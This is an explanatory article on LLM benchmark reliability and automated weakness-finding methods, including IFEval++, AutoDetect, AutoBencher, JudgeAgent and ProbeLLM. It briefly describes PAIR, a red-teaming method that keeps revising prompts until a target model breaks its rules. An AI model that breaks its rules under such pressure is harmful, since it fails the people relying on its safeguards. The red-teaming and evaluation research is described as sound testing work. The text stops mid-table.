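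Dong and colleagues first tried this in a pilot experiment with the 48 IFEval prompts that set a word limit. GPT-5-mini turned each prompt into a template with two blanks, one for the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and one for the number. Dong and colleagues combined each relation with every multiple of 10 from 50 to 800 (76 numbers), which gave 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B failed many cases when the limit changed from "at most 600" words to "at most 610", although any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second. "Around" was the hardest relation, and the larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable.

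### IFEval++: nine variants of every prompt

Dong and colleagues then built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three of each kind. One of the original prompts asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. These are examples of its variants:

| Kind of change | New request | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | a "blog-style article" on the best strategies for sleeping well, at least 400 words long | at least 400 words |
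| Added distractor | the original request, plus an instruction to put a blank line between paragraphs | at least 400 words |
| Changed constraint | the same blog post in around 450 words | around 450 words |

Some instructions, such as answering in JSON, have no number to change. In those cases the variant keeps the instruction and changes the task.

A language model writes the variants, so some of them are faulty. GPT-5-mini compares each variant with the code that will score it and flags any mismatch. When the researchers deliberately put errors into 900 prompts, this checker caught 898. It also flags some good variants, but this does little harm because the system generates replacements. The researchers also corrected about 50 of the original IFEval prompts. One had asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while its scoring code required fewer than six.

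The score for a group of k related prompts is

reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k prompts, and 0 otherwise

and the benchmark score is the average over all 541 groups. With k = 10, a group consists of the original prompt and its nine variants. A single impossible variant would therefore make every model fail the group. GPT-5 passed 78.4% of the groups, so at most 21.6% can contain one.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop, 18.3%, from 95.9% on IFEval to 78.4% on IFEval++. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, 61.8%. Gemma-3-27B rose from 17th to 7th among the 26 open models, which the researchers take as a sign that reliability is a separate property from accuracy. But the scores behind these ranks were close. In accuracy, 7th and 17th place were only 3.3 points apart, and on IFEval++ the models from 2nd to 8th place were within 2.2 points of each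 other, about one standard error.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Any model that sometimes fails will do worse if it has to succeed ten times in a row. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each of ten prompts, it would pass all ten with probability

0.959¹⁰ = 0.66

or 66%. For 20 runs the effect is even stronger. *PrefPO* (2026), which presents a method for improving prompts, notes that a prompt that works 95% of the time will pass all 20 runs only about 36% of the time.

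GPT-5's 78.4% is well above 66%, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the groups. The drop on its own is therefore no proof that the model is inconsistent. But 66% is not a very good baseline either, because it treats all prompts as equally difficult. A better one is to give the model the same prompt ten times. Dong and colleagues did this with four models, and the third column below adds what independent tries would give:

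| Model | Original prompts | Ten independent tries | Same prompt ten times | Original and nine variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 44% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Repetition alone produced about a third of Llama's total drop and slightly more than half of the drop for each Qwen model. These shares are approximate because the repeated runs used a setting that makes responses more random, while the runs on the variants always used the most probable next token.

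The rest of the drop comes from changing the prompts, but this may be partly because some of the new prompts are harder. A distractor gives the model one more instruction to follow, and "around 450 words" is harder than "at least 400". Rephrasing is the purest test of sensitivity to wording, and it had the smallest effect. Llama passed 92.1% of the original prompts. It passed the original and all three rephrasings in 88.9% of groups, but it passed the original and all three variants with distractors in only 80.0%. Most of this model's apparent sensitivity to wording therefore seems to be trouble with additional or different requirements.

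### Which instructions are least stable

The results for each type of instruction are more useful for finding a specific weakness. On average, six strong models passed 99.1% of the prompts that asked for a title in double angle brackets, and passed all ten prompts in 96.0% of the groups. For the instruction to write only in capital letters, the figures were 79.7% and 38.7%.

GPT-5 also had difficulty with capital letters. The percentages imply that it passed 201 of 250 prompts, which came in 25 groups of 10. The 49 failures fell in 14 of the groups, whereas independent failures would have affected about 22. GPT-5 evidently failed some of these requests repeatedly, and a tester would do well to read those first. IFEval alone would have provided only 25 prompts of this type.

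The models also differed widely in how reliably they followed word limits. GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 88.0% of the groups, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40.0%. Dong and colleagues suspect that models struggle to count words because they process text as tokens, which often don't match whole words, but they did not test this explanation.

### Failures on a single variant

A model can also fail one variant and handle all the others perfectly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 18 recent models. Its benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Each model answered every prompt six times. The main score is the chance that 16 responses, four to each prompt in a family, are all correct.

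GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single responses correct and a family score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of single responses right, but its family score was only 63.0%. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed all six times, and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

Kelly and colleagues also calculated what the family score would be if success on each prompt were independent of success on the others. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a prompt correctly four times in a row, so its score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual score was only slightly higher, at 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had just one prompt that the model got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly all six times. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture may therefore count them correctly in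 the next.

The troublesome prompt was often the same one for different models. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 responses to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong responses across the other three prompts. Reviewers had checked that all four prompts required the same reasoning. Variants that look equivalent to a person can evidently differ a lot in difficulty for models, so a tester who sees a model fail one of several variants should look for something odd in that prompt before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

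These failure rates do not apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, though 16 of the 18 models they tested were newer than that selection.

### Variation caused by the scoring

In some experiments, the model's answers barely change when the prompt is varied, but the scoring program accepts one form of the answer and rejects another. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model read the written answers instead, the standard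 deviation fell to half a point. On MATH, a program that recognizes equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artifact of rigid scoring. The evidence for this is strong for average scores, but individual items were less stable. When people checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, their verdict was the same with all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, it was the same for 52%. Gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others, so a model with a steady average may still get a particular question right with one phrasing and wrong with another.

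### Are static tests broken?

Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*. They argue that scores on MMLU and GSM8K fall sharply after changes that preserve the meaning, such as reordering the answer options, and that this is unavoidable when benchmarks use fixed items and developers train models on much of the web. They consider the faults of static benchmarks structural and want programs to generate new items for each evaluation. They think the remaining faults of these dynamic benchmarks are tractable.

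The criticism of static benchmarks is right about memorization, because careful writing does not keep published items out of training data. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts private for this reason. But a drop after rewording does not always indicate memorization, since chance, harder variants and rigid scoring can also cause one. A static benchmark can also measure reliability, as IFEval++ does with the same 5,410 prompts for every model. IFEval did not reveal the inconsistency because it has only one version of each prompt.

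The faults of dynamic tests are easier to manage when new items are easy to check. Checking is fairly easy for IFEval++, because a short program scores the answers and the checker can read its code. It was much harder for *Humanity's First Exam*. Kelly and colleagues started their audit with 251 families whose original prompt most people had solved, and removed 115 because of ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or grading problems. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) proposed criteria for dynamic benchmarks and found that the existing ones did not fully meet them.

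*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* analyzes a repeated cycle in which people collect new data in response to a model and developers then train on that data. It proves that progress can stall after only three rounds and that wrong labels make the problem worse. This applies to benchmarks that also supply training data, so it is only indirectly relevant to testing. Overall, "tractable" seems fair for instructions that a program can verify and optimistic for most other tasks.

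### ArenaBencher: keeping the hardest variants

Language models can write far more variants than anyone wants to use, so the tester needs some way to choose between them. Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ARENABENCHER*, keep the ones that cause the most trouble for a group of models. For each item in a benchmark, the system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o describes the skill that the item tests.
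2. It writes five variants that should test the same skill, with answers.
3. GPT-4o also acts as the judge and discards variants with wrong answers.
4. The system draws three of the six models at random and measures each one's loss, ℓ, on every remaining variant. A higher loss means a worse result. The variant's score is the average:

   score = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃) / 3

5. The three variants with the highest scores become examples for GPT-4o to imitate in the next round. After three rounds, the highest-scoring variant replaces the original item.

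On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 26.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 90.1% to 58.6% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Three experts examined 100 of the new items and judged that 96 were correct and 95 tested the same skill as the originals. Faulty items therefore explain only a small part of the drop. One faulty item left out a time needed for the calculation and added a division that the original didn't require.

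A drop of this kind is weak evidence of how reliable the original skill was. ArenaBencher instructs GPT-4o to make the items harder and then picks the hardest, so lower scores are almost guaranteed. *PrefPO* includes a simpler example of the same effect. Its IFEval-Hard set consists of the 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 runs. GPT-4o's score drops by 41.4 points on this set and GPT-5.2's by 15. GPT-4o's drop was probably going to be unusually large anyway, because the prompts were selected based on its own failures.

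ArenaBencher's averaging also favors faults that several models share. Suppose one variant has losses of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on the three models, and another has 0.5 on each. The first averages 0.37 and the second 0.5, so the system keeps the second and discards the first, which exposed a severe problem in one model.

Liu and colleagues want this because they consider items tuned to one model's weaknesses unfair to that model. They also say that ArenaBencher makes it easier to tell models apart, but in their results separability, their measure of this, fell on all three benchmarks when three models gave feedback, on GSM8K from 15.2 to 12.2. They measure separability by how far the models' accuracies are from the average, and fairness by how close the models' numbers of failures are to the average. These are two versions of the same quantity, and in their results they add up to 100 apart from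 rounding, so one can rise only if the other falls.

A tester interested in one target model can instead score variants only by that model's loss. The model will have failed some of the selected variants by chance, so the tester should rerun all the selected variants and count only the new responses. Some methods for finding failure modes also vary items as one step in a larger search.

### Weaknesses that no variant reaches

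Variants have the same gaps as the benchmark they come from. IFEval++ is built entirely on IFEval's 25 types of instruction. IFBench adds 58 other types because models that follow the familiar ones often do not generalize to new ones. A tester could reword the request for a blog post about sleep many times without finding a failure on any of those 58 types.

Variants also use the original benchmark's scoring. IFEval++, like IFEval, checks whether a response meets the constraints but doesn't check its content. Testers need entirely new items to find failures that the original benchmark neither covers nor scores.

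## Generating new tests aimed at one model

Language models can write new questions as well as reword old ones, and a program can choose each question based on what the target model just got wrong. Safety researchers were already using this idea to provoke harmful responses when Cheng and colleagues applied it to instruction following, high-school mathematics and Python coding in 2024. They say their system, AutoDetect, was the first to look for weaknesses automatically across several general tasks.

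### How AutoDetect chooses its questions

GPT-4 plays three roles in AutoDetect. The Examiner decides what to test, the Questioner writes the questions, and the Assessor studies the failures.

1. The Examiner receives a short description of a task and divides it into categories, with up to six points to test in each. People revise this list slightly.
2. For each point, the Questioner writes five seed questions. GPT-4 writes reference answers, the target model responds, and GPT-4 scores each response on a ten-point scale. Its instructions are to give a wrong answer no more than 3.
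3. The Questioner sees earlier questions on the point with their scores, lowest first, and writes a new one meant to score below 3. The question must still be solvable. The target model answers it, and the scored result joins the history. This step runs ten times.
4. The Assessor reads the average scores and some of the failures, and either stops or proposes a new point. The Examiner accepts the point if it is important, different enough from the others, and testable with text alone. The process then returns to step 2.

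The result is the identification success rate:

identification success rate = responses scored 3 or lower / all responses

Each point gets 15 questions, so a category with six points gets 90. Judging from its percentages, GLM-4-Air failed 41 of its 90 coding questions on mathematics and algorithms. The 95% Wilson interval for that failure rate is 36% to 56%, which is above the model's 28.7% failure rate for coding as a whole. But the interval assumes that questions are independent, whereas each new question here builds on earlier ones. If results on the same point had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about 30% to 61%. The category would probably still be a weakness, but the lower end of the interval would be only just above the overall coding failure rate.

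### What it found in ten models

Cheng and colleagues tested six open models and four closed ones. These are some of the identification success rates:

| Target model | Instructions | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 43.3% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| Claude-3-sonnet | 19.2% | 43.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Mistral Large | 20.3% | 33.9% | 26.4% | 26.8% |
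| GLM-4-Air | 17.8% | 33.4% | 28.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama3-70b | 10.2% | 38.7% | 15.7% | 21.5% |

All these models are long superseded, so the figures are now useful mainly for judging the method.

Some of the failures were on questions that look easy. Mistral Large scored over 90% on GSM8K, but when asked for the largest angle of a triangle with sides of 7, 24 and 25, it answered about 82.82 degrees. The angle is 90 degrees, because 7² + 24² = 25². GPT-3.5 gave 21 as the tenth term of the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, but 21 is the eighth term and the tenth is 55. Mistral-7b mistakenly imported a module instead of its functions.

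Cheng and colleagues conclude that models can do well on hard tasks and still fail simple ones. The examples support this, but they are single failures that the researchers selected. Mistral Large may have solved the next triangle problem correctly, so a tester should look at the rest of that point's history before calling angles a weakness.

### More failures of fewer kinds

A test that evidently used Llama2-7b as the target model compared AutoDetect with three other methods. Self-Instruct writes new questions by imitating existing ones, without using the target's answers. OPRO gives a language model its past attempts and their scores, and the model tries to write a better one. PAIR comes from safety research, where it keeps revising a prompt until the target breaks its rules.

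The table gives the share of questions that the target failed. The numbers in brackets are BLEU-4 scores, which measure how many short word sequences the questions share, so a lower score means more varied questions.

| Method | Instructions | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 20.4% (0.40) | 71.5% (0.66) | 38.7% (0.87) |
| OPRO | 72.9% (0.41) | 93.2% (0.48) | 95.1% (0.38) |
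| PAIR | 62.3% (0.45) | 95.2% (0.62) | 83.3% (0.69) |
| AutoDetect, search only | 56.8% (0.25) | 96.1% (0.42) | 92.4% (0.46) |

OPRO found more failures than AutoDetect in instruction following and coding, and PAIR found more in instruction following. Cheng and colleagues explain that these two methods kept exploiting the same weaknesses. The identification success rate doesn't measure this repetition because it counts only individual failures. PAIR also cost three times as much as the other methods.

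The evidence that AutoDetect's questions are more varied than other methods' is good for instruction following but weaker for coding, where OPRO's questions had less wording in common. Cheng and colleagues also sorted every method's questions into AutoDetect's own categories and found that AutoDetect's were the most evenly spread, but this result was almost certain because AutoDetect works through those categories one by one. As further evidence, they trained the target model on each method's questions and found that AutoDetect's helped most.

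AutoDetect's figures in this table count only the questions from step 3. In instruction following, Llama2-7b failed 56.8% of those questions, but 43.3% when the seed questions are included. There are five seed questions for every ten from step 3, so if both figures come from the same run, it failed about 16% of the seed questions. The same calculation gives about 74% for mathematics and 40% for coding. These seed-question failure rates are close to Self-Instruct's rates, so nearly all of AutoDetect's advantage in finding failures seems to come from using the target's earlier answers.

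Part of that advantage may come from the later questions simply being harder. The Questioner is instructed to write complex and difficult questions, and a weak model will fail more of those whatever their topic. To check this, a tester could give the later questions to another model of similar overall ability. If that model fails them just as often, the search has found harder questions but not a weakness specific to the target.

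### Weaknesses or general ability?

AutoDetect's results ranked the ten models almost as Chatbot Arena did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign that AutoDetect could also serve as a dynamic benchmark. The agreement suggests that the scoring is sensible, but an average score that tracks general ability so closely can add little to what a leaderboard already shows. Anyone using AutoDetect to find a particular fault has to look at the individual results behind the average.

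Over three runs of AutoDetect on Llama2-7b, the identification success rate stayed between 43.3% and 47.7% for instruction following, 87.7% and 88.8% for mathematics, and 74.8% and 79.2% for coding. Although these rates were fairly stable, the problems AutoDetect found varied from run to run, so the list of failures, which is what a developer needs, depends partly on chance.

The points that the Assessor adds are the most specific part of the output. In one category, instructions that set up a scenario, the added points included business, humorous and financial scenarios for Llama2-7b, and historical, poetic and satirical ones for GPT-3.5. Cheng and colleagues see these differences as evidence that AutoDetect pinpoints each model's weaknesses. They may be right, but different runs on the same model also find different problems. Testing GPT-3.5 on financial scenarios and Llama2-7b on satirical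 ones would show whether the models really differ.

AutoDetect also relies on GPT-4 being better than the target. GPT-4 has to write a question that the target fails, answer it correctly, and recognize the target's mistake. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes much harder when the target is as strong as the model testing it. This is now common in tests of leading models.

### AutoBencher: stating what a good test looks like

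*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) tests strong models by giving the question writer information that the target doesn't get. For history, economics and science, GPT-4 writes questions and answers from Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it writes Python code that calculates the answer, and the target must answer without the code. For other languages, it writes the question in English and a translation system translates it.

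This seems to make a large difference. ChatGPT scored over 97% on questions from LM-Examiner, an earlier system whose question writer works from memory, but only about 60% on questions from AutoBencher.

The other new element is an explicit goal. AutoBencher searches for a topic, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution", whose questions have certain properties:

- **Salience** means that the topic matters. For most subjects, its Wikipedia article must have at least 500,000 views. In mathematics, people decide.
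- **Difficulty** is the error rate of the best model, or 1 minus the highest accuracy.
- **Separability** is how far the models' accuracies are from their mean, on average.
- **Novelty** is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and the accuracies that a regression predicts from existing benchmarks.

Among salient topics, the best one has the highest value of

J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

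Suppose three models score 80%, 60% and 40% on a topic. Difficulty is 0.2 and separability is 0.133. If existing benchmarks predict the same order, novelty is 0 and J is about 1.5. If they predict the reverse order, novelty is 2 and J is about 3.5. The novelty term therefore raises J for topics where a general factor of ability can't explain how the models rank.

The search runs for eight rounds. In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions for every topic that passes the salience check. One model, the candidate, answers them. GPT-4 then receives the candidate's accuracy on all earlier topics and proposes five more that should be harder. At the end, AutoBencher tests all the models, calculates J for every topic, and writes a larger set of questions on the topic with the highest J. A run costs about $15, most of it for writing questions.

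Li and colleagues compared the results with human-written benchmarks on the same subjects:

| Subject | Novelty, human-written | Novelty, AutoBencher | Best model's error rate, human-written | Best model's error rate, AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 | 0.39 | 10.3% | 44.0% |
| Economics | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.6% | 32.1% |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.39 | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | 0.24 | 0.84 | 38.6% | 51.4% |
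| Several languages | 0.24 | 0.57 | 60.6% | 11.3% |

The AutoBencher paper reports that its method did better on every property in every subject. But its own figures show that the questions in several languages were much easier than the human-written ones, and that separability in mathematics fell from 0.178 to 0.122.

Using the candidate's results helped the search find hard topics. When GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing those results, the best model's error rate was 25.7% in history, 20.6% in economics and 14.4% in science, well below the figures for the full system.

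Some topics produced surprising rankings. Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on the human-written economics tests but came 16th on Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production. OpenChat-3.5, a much smaller model, rose from 8th to 2nd. Gemini Pro also fell seven places on the Permian extinction, the most severe mass extinction known.

Ranks exaggerate these apparent gaps in knowledge. In economics, the models' accuracies were on average only 2.6 points from the mean, so a model could drop many places by losing a few points. AutoBencher also selects topics partly because their rankings are surprising, and among up to 40 topics some surprises will be due to chance. The questions can also be odd. One on the Permian extinction asks, in garbled wording, for a ratio of carbon isotopes in buried organic matter, and the expected answer is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". A model could get that wrong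 and still know a good deal about the extinction.

For a tester with one target model, the final selection works against the purpose. If the target scores 40% on a topic where the best model scores 100%, the topic's difficulty is zero. The regression offers a simple alternative. It already predicts how well the target should do on each topic, so the tester could rank topics by

shortfall = predicted accuracy − actual accuracy

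and write new questions on those with the largest shortfalls. This still requires results from several other models.

### JudgeAgent: follow-up questions at the right level

AutoDetect is designed to ask increasingly hard questions. If the target model is already failing, easier questions may be more informative because they can show where its knowledge ends. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) can make its questions either harder or easier, as an oral examiner would.

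JudgeAgent starts with three questions from an existing benchmark and adds up to three rounds of new ones. A correct answer earns 1 point on an easy question, 1.5 on a medium one, and 2 on a hard one. Questions without a level count as medium. The average over all the questions so far determines the next level:

average = points earned / questions asked

The next question is easy if the average is at most 0.5, medium if it is at most 1, and hard otherwise. Suppose the target gets two of the three benchmark questions right. Its average is 3/3 = 1, so the next question is medium. If the target answers correctly, its average rises to 4.5/4 = 1.125 and the next question is hard. If it gets the hard question wrong, its average drops to 4.5/5 = 0.9 and the next question is medium again.

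JudgeAgent draws the content of its new questions from a context graph. To build the graph, a language model extracts names and concepts from a collection of reference texts, and the program links any two that appear in the same passage or document. JudgeAgent then finds the concepts in the benchmark questions, follows the links to related concepts, and writes new questions from the texts in which those concepts appear.

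In one example, GLM4-Flash incorrectly answered a medical question about an abdominal injury. The graph linked closed abdominal injury and peritonitis to ruptured spleens and injuries of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. GLM4-Flash then failed every question that combined a duodenal injury with a closed abdominal injury. This finding is far more specific than a low score in medicine, but it is based on very few answers because there were at most three rounds of new questions.

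After the questions, JudgeAgent writes suggestions for the target, such as an explanation of a concept it seems to misunderstand. The main test of the system is whether the target does better on the original questions when it has these suggestions in its prompt. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, *JudgeAgent* reports these accuracies:

| Target model | No suggestions | Suggestions based on benchmark questions only | Suggestions from the full system |
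|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-Flash | 80.1% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 89.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.7% | 93.0% | 96.4% |

The new questions account for about half of GLM4-Flash's gain, a third of GPT-4.1's and nearly three quarters of Qwen3's. The graph and the changes of level also contributed. GLM4-Flash's gain fell from 12.7 points to 8.5 without the graph and to 9.6 with fixed levels.

A suggestion could also help by giving away the answer. To check this, Shi and colleagues gave the models suggestions written for other questions on related concepts. GLM4-Flash still gained 7.1 points, compared with 9.1 from suggestions for the same questions, and GPT-4.1 gained 5.6 compared with 6.9. About four fifths of the benefit carried over, so leaked answers can't explain most of it.

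But good medical advice might help any model, whether or not it addresses that model's weakness. Swapping suggestions between models would be a more convincing test. If GLM4-Flash gained as much from suggestions written for Qwen3 as from those written for it, the interviews would be producing useful facts about medicine in general.

A contamination experiment gives stronger support for asking new questions. The researchers deliberately trained three small models on the benchmark questions. Llama3-8B's accuracy on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that require combining several news articles, rose from 48.8% to 88.5%, but its accuracy on JudgeAgent's first round of new questions rose only from 28.3% to 29.6%. On MedQA, the same training raised its benchmark score by 20 points and lowered its score on the new questions by 4 points. A tester who suspects memorization could use follow-up questions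 to check for it, even without trusting the suggestions.

### A teacher, an orchestrator and a student

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol with three roles, each played by a language model. The teacher writes a problem, the orchestrator checks whether it is clear and fair, and the student, which is the target model, tries to solve it.

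If the student fails, the problem goes into the benchmark. If the student succeeds, the orchestrator uses the student's explanation to send the teacher instructions for making the problem harder. The orchestrator checks the new version, and the student attempts it. This repeats until the student fails or the attempts run out. If the teacher can't produce a valid harder version, the last valid one goes into the benchmark even though the student solved it.

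The problems involve finding a flaw in a text, such as a contradiction, an unclear pronoun or an off-topic sentence. An easy problem has four sentences about cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) and one about photosynthesis. In a harder version, the off-topic sentence is about social conformity, which is also a topic in psychology.

Yoa and colleagues created four sets of 700 problems, each with a single model in all three roles. They then tested twelve models on the first and final versions. GPT-4o's accuracy on the set it generated fell from 94.3% to 72.4%. Across all models and sets, the average drop in the published results is about 28 points. The average stated in the text is 37.3 points, which is closer to the relative drop.

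Without the orchestrator, the test seems to be harder partly because more of its problems are bad. GPT-4o scored 68.3% on the set it generated without the orchestrator, four points lower than on the set it generated with it. But when GPT-4o reviewed the problems, it approved only 38% of those made without the orchestrator, compared with 87% of those made with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's approval rate rose from 56% to 90% with the orchestrator. Gemini 2.0 Flash approved at least 99% in both cases, so its reviews barely distinguished the two sets.

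Some doubtful problems probably remained. In one of the seven tasks, the model has to decide whether five sentences are in a coherent order, so random guessing would be right about half the time. On the set that Gemini 2.0 Flash generated, Gemini itself scored 3% and GPT-4o scored 6%. Scores this far below chance mean that the models consistently disagreed with the reference answers. They may have missed subtle changes in the order, or the changed order may still have been coherent. Yoa and colleagues treat Claude 3.5 Haiku's 55% on this task as a possible specialized strength, but that score is close to chance.

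The four sets also allow a direct check of whether the problems exposed weaknesses of the student in particular. If they did, each model should do worst on its own set compared with the other models. These are the accuracies on the final versions, with each model's own set in bold:

| Model tested | GPT-4o's set | Gemini 2.0 Flash's set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's set | Llama 3.3 70B's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
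| GPT-4o | **72.4%** | 44.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9% | **44.3%** | 61.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.9% | 47.4% | **63.3%** | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.4% | 43.6% | 64.6% | **51.4%** |

None of the four models has the lowest score on its own set, and on GPT-4o's set all four score within a point of each other. Yoa and colleagues argue from this that the problems must require general reasoning, because other models would find them easy if the protocol had exploited narrow blind spots of the student. That is a reasonable defense of the sets as benchmarks for comparing models, but the result is negative for someone hoping to find one model's narrow blind spots.

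The experiment may understate what the protocol can do, because the teacher was always the same model as the student, and a model may be bad at writing problems about things it doesn't understand. Yoa and colleagues also tried a mixed team, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the teacher, GPT-4o as the orchestrator and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the student. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 54.6% on the resulting problems, compared with an average of 58.9% on the four original sets, while GPT-4o rose from 56.0% to 57.6%. A search aimed at Gemini 2.0 Flash should produce this pattern, but the gap between the two models on the new problems is only three points and comes from one run.

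GPT-4o solved 72.4% of the final problems in its own set when it took them as a test, even though the protocol is meant to stop when the student fails. In some cases the teacher must have run out of valid harder versions, and in others GPT-4o may have failed once by chance, so a single failure may not reveal a real weakness. A tester looking for weaknesses specific to the target could keep a problem only if the target fails it again on several new attempts and a model of similar overall ability solves it.

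## Searching for recurring failure modes

A tester with a few hundred failed questions still has to work out how many different problems caused them. Fifty failures may come from fifty gaps in the model's knowledge or from one recurring error. AutoDetect sorts failures mainly by what it was testing, and AutoBencher reports a hard topic, so the tester has to find the shared mistakes by reading the failed questions and answers.

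Huang and colleagues built ProbeLLM to automate this step as well. It searches for failures, groups them partly by the mistake the model made, and describes each group in words.

### A broad branch and a narrow branch

The search starts from an existing benchmark. ProbeLLM runs the target model on the benchmark's questions until it has a set number of failures. Each failure then becomes a starting point in two trees of questions, which grow in different ways:

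- In the broad tree, which Huang and colleagues call Macro, the program groups the questions tried so far by meaning and takes one representative from each group. A language model then writes a question on a topic unlike any of them. After failures on motion, heat and optics, for example, it might write about quantum entanglement.
- In the narrow tree, called Micro, the language model takes one earlier question and changes a detail, such as a name or a quantity, without leaving the topic.

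The question writer, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, can run Python code and search the web to write each question and work out its reference answer. The target model answers the question, and a judge model compares its response with the reference answer. The new question then goes into the tree below the one it came from.

### Choosing the next test

The program has to decide which tree gets the next test. It uses a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, where it decides which moves to examine further. Each branch v gets a score:

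score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N(v) is the number of tests so far in the branch, E(v) is how many of them the target failed, and N(u) is the total number of tests across the competing branches. The first term is the branch's failure rate, so it favors exploiting branches where the target often fails. The second term is large for branches with few tests, so it favors exploration. The program picks the branch with the highest score. According to ProbeLLM's documentation page *MCTS Search Engine*, the weight β is 1.414 by default, and untested branches go first.

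Suppose the target has failed 1 of 4 broad tests and 4 of 6 narrow ones. With made-up results, the next few choices could go like this:

| Test | Broad: failed | Broad: score | Narrow: failed | Narrow: score | Choice | Target's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 of 4 | 1.32 | 4 of 6 | 1.54 | narrow | right |
| 12 | 1 of 4 | 1.34 | 4 of 7 | 1.40 | narrow | right |
| 13 | 1 of 4 | 1.36 | 4 of 8 | 1.29 | broad | wrong |
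| 14 | 2 of 5 | 1.41 | 4 of 8 | 1.30 | broad | right |
| 15 | 2 of 6 | 1.27 | 4 of 8 | 1.31 | narrow | |

For test 11, the broad score is 1/4 + 1.414 × √(ln 10 / 4) = 1.32. The search chooses the narrow branch for tests 11 and 12 because of its high failure rate, but the model answers both correctly, which lowers that rate to 50%. For test 13 the search chooses the broad branch, even though its failure rate is only 25%, because it has had half as many tests. With β = 0.3, the narrow branch would still have scored higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.49, and the search would have kept rewriting questions on the same topics.

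After choosing a tree, the program applies the same formula to the questions inside it. It moves down from question to question until it reaches one that has room for another child.

The formula counts failures but not kinds of failure. Huang and colleagues say that a good search should find many failure modes with enough examples of each, and they suggest a measure for this:

U = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … + min(n_K, m)

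Here n₁ is the number of failures in the first mode, and m is a cap. If m is 5, twelve failures of one kind and three of another are worth 5 + 3 = 8, and further failures of the first kind add nothing. This capped total is hard to optimize directly, so the selection formula doesn't include it. A question whose variants all fail for the same reason therefore keeps its high score for some time, and the search relies on the broad tree for variety.

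*ProEval* balances the same two aims with predictions. It uses a statistical model to estimate how badly the target will do on a question, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. A question is worth trying if

predicted error + β × uncertainty ≥ threshold

With β = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a question with a predicted error of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.3 qualifies, but one with a predicted error of 0.45 and an uncertainty of 0.02 does not. The predictions come from other models' results or from similar questions, so the program can assess a question without running the target on it. To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, it chooses a topic before it writes a question. *ProEval* reports failure rates two to five times those of other methods that generate questions with language models, and more varied failures. The program looks for regions where the target fails, but the tester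 has to work out what the failures have in common.

### Why topic alone is a poor guide

The obvious way to sort failures is by the meaning of the question. These three made-up failures show the problem:

| | Question | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A | How many feet does a stone fall in two seconds? | converts meters to feet wrongly |
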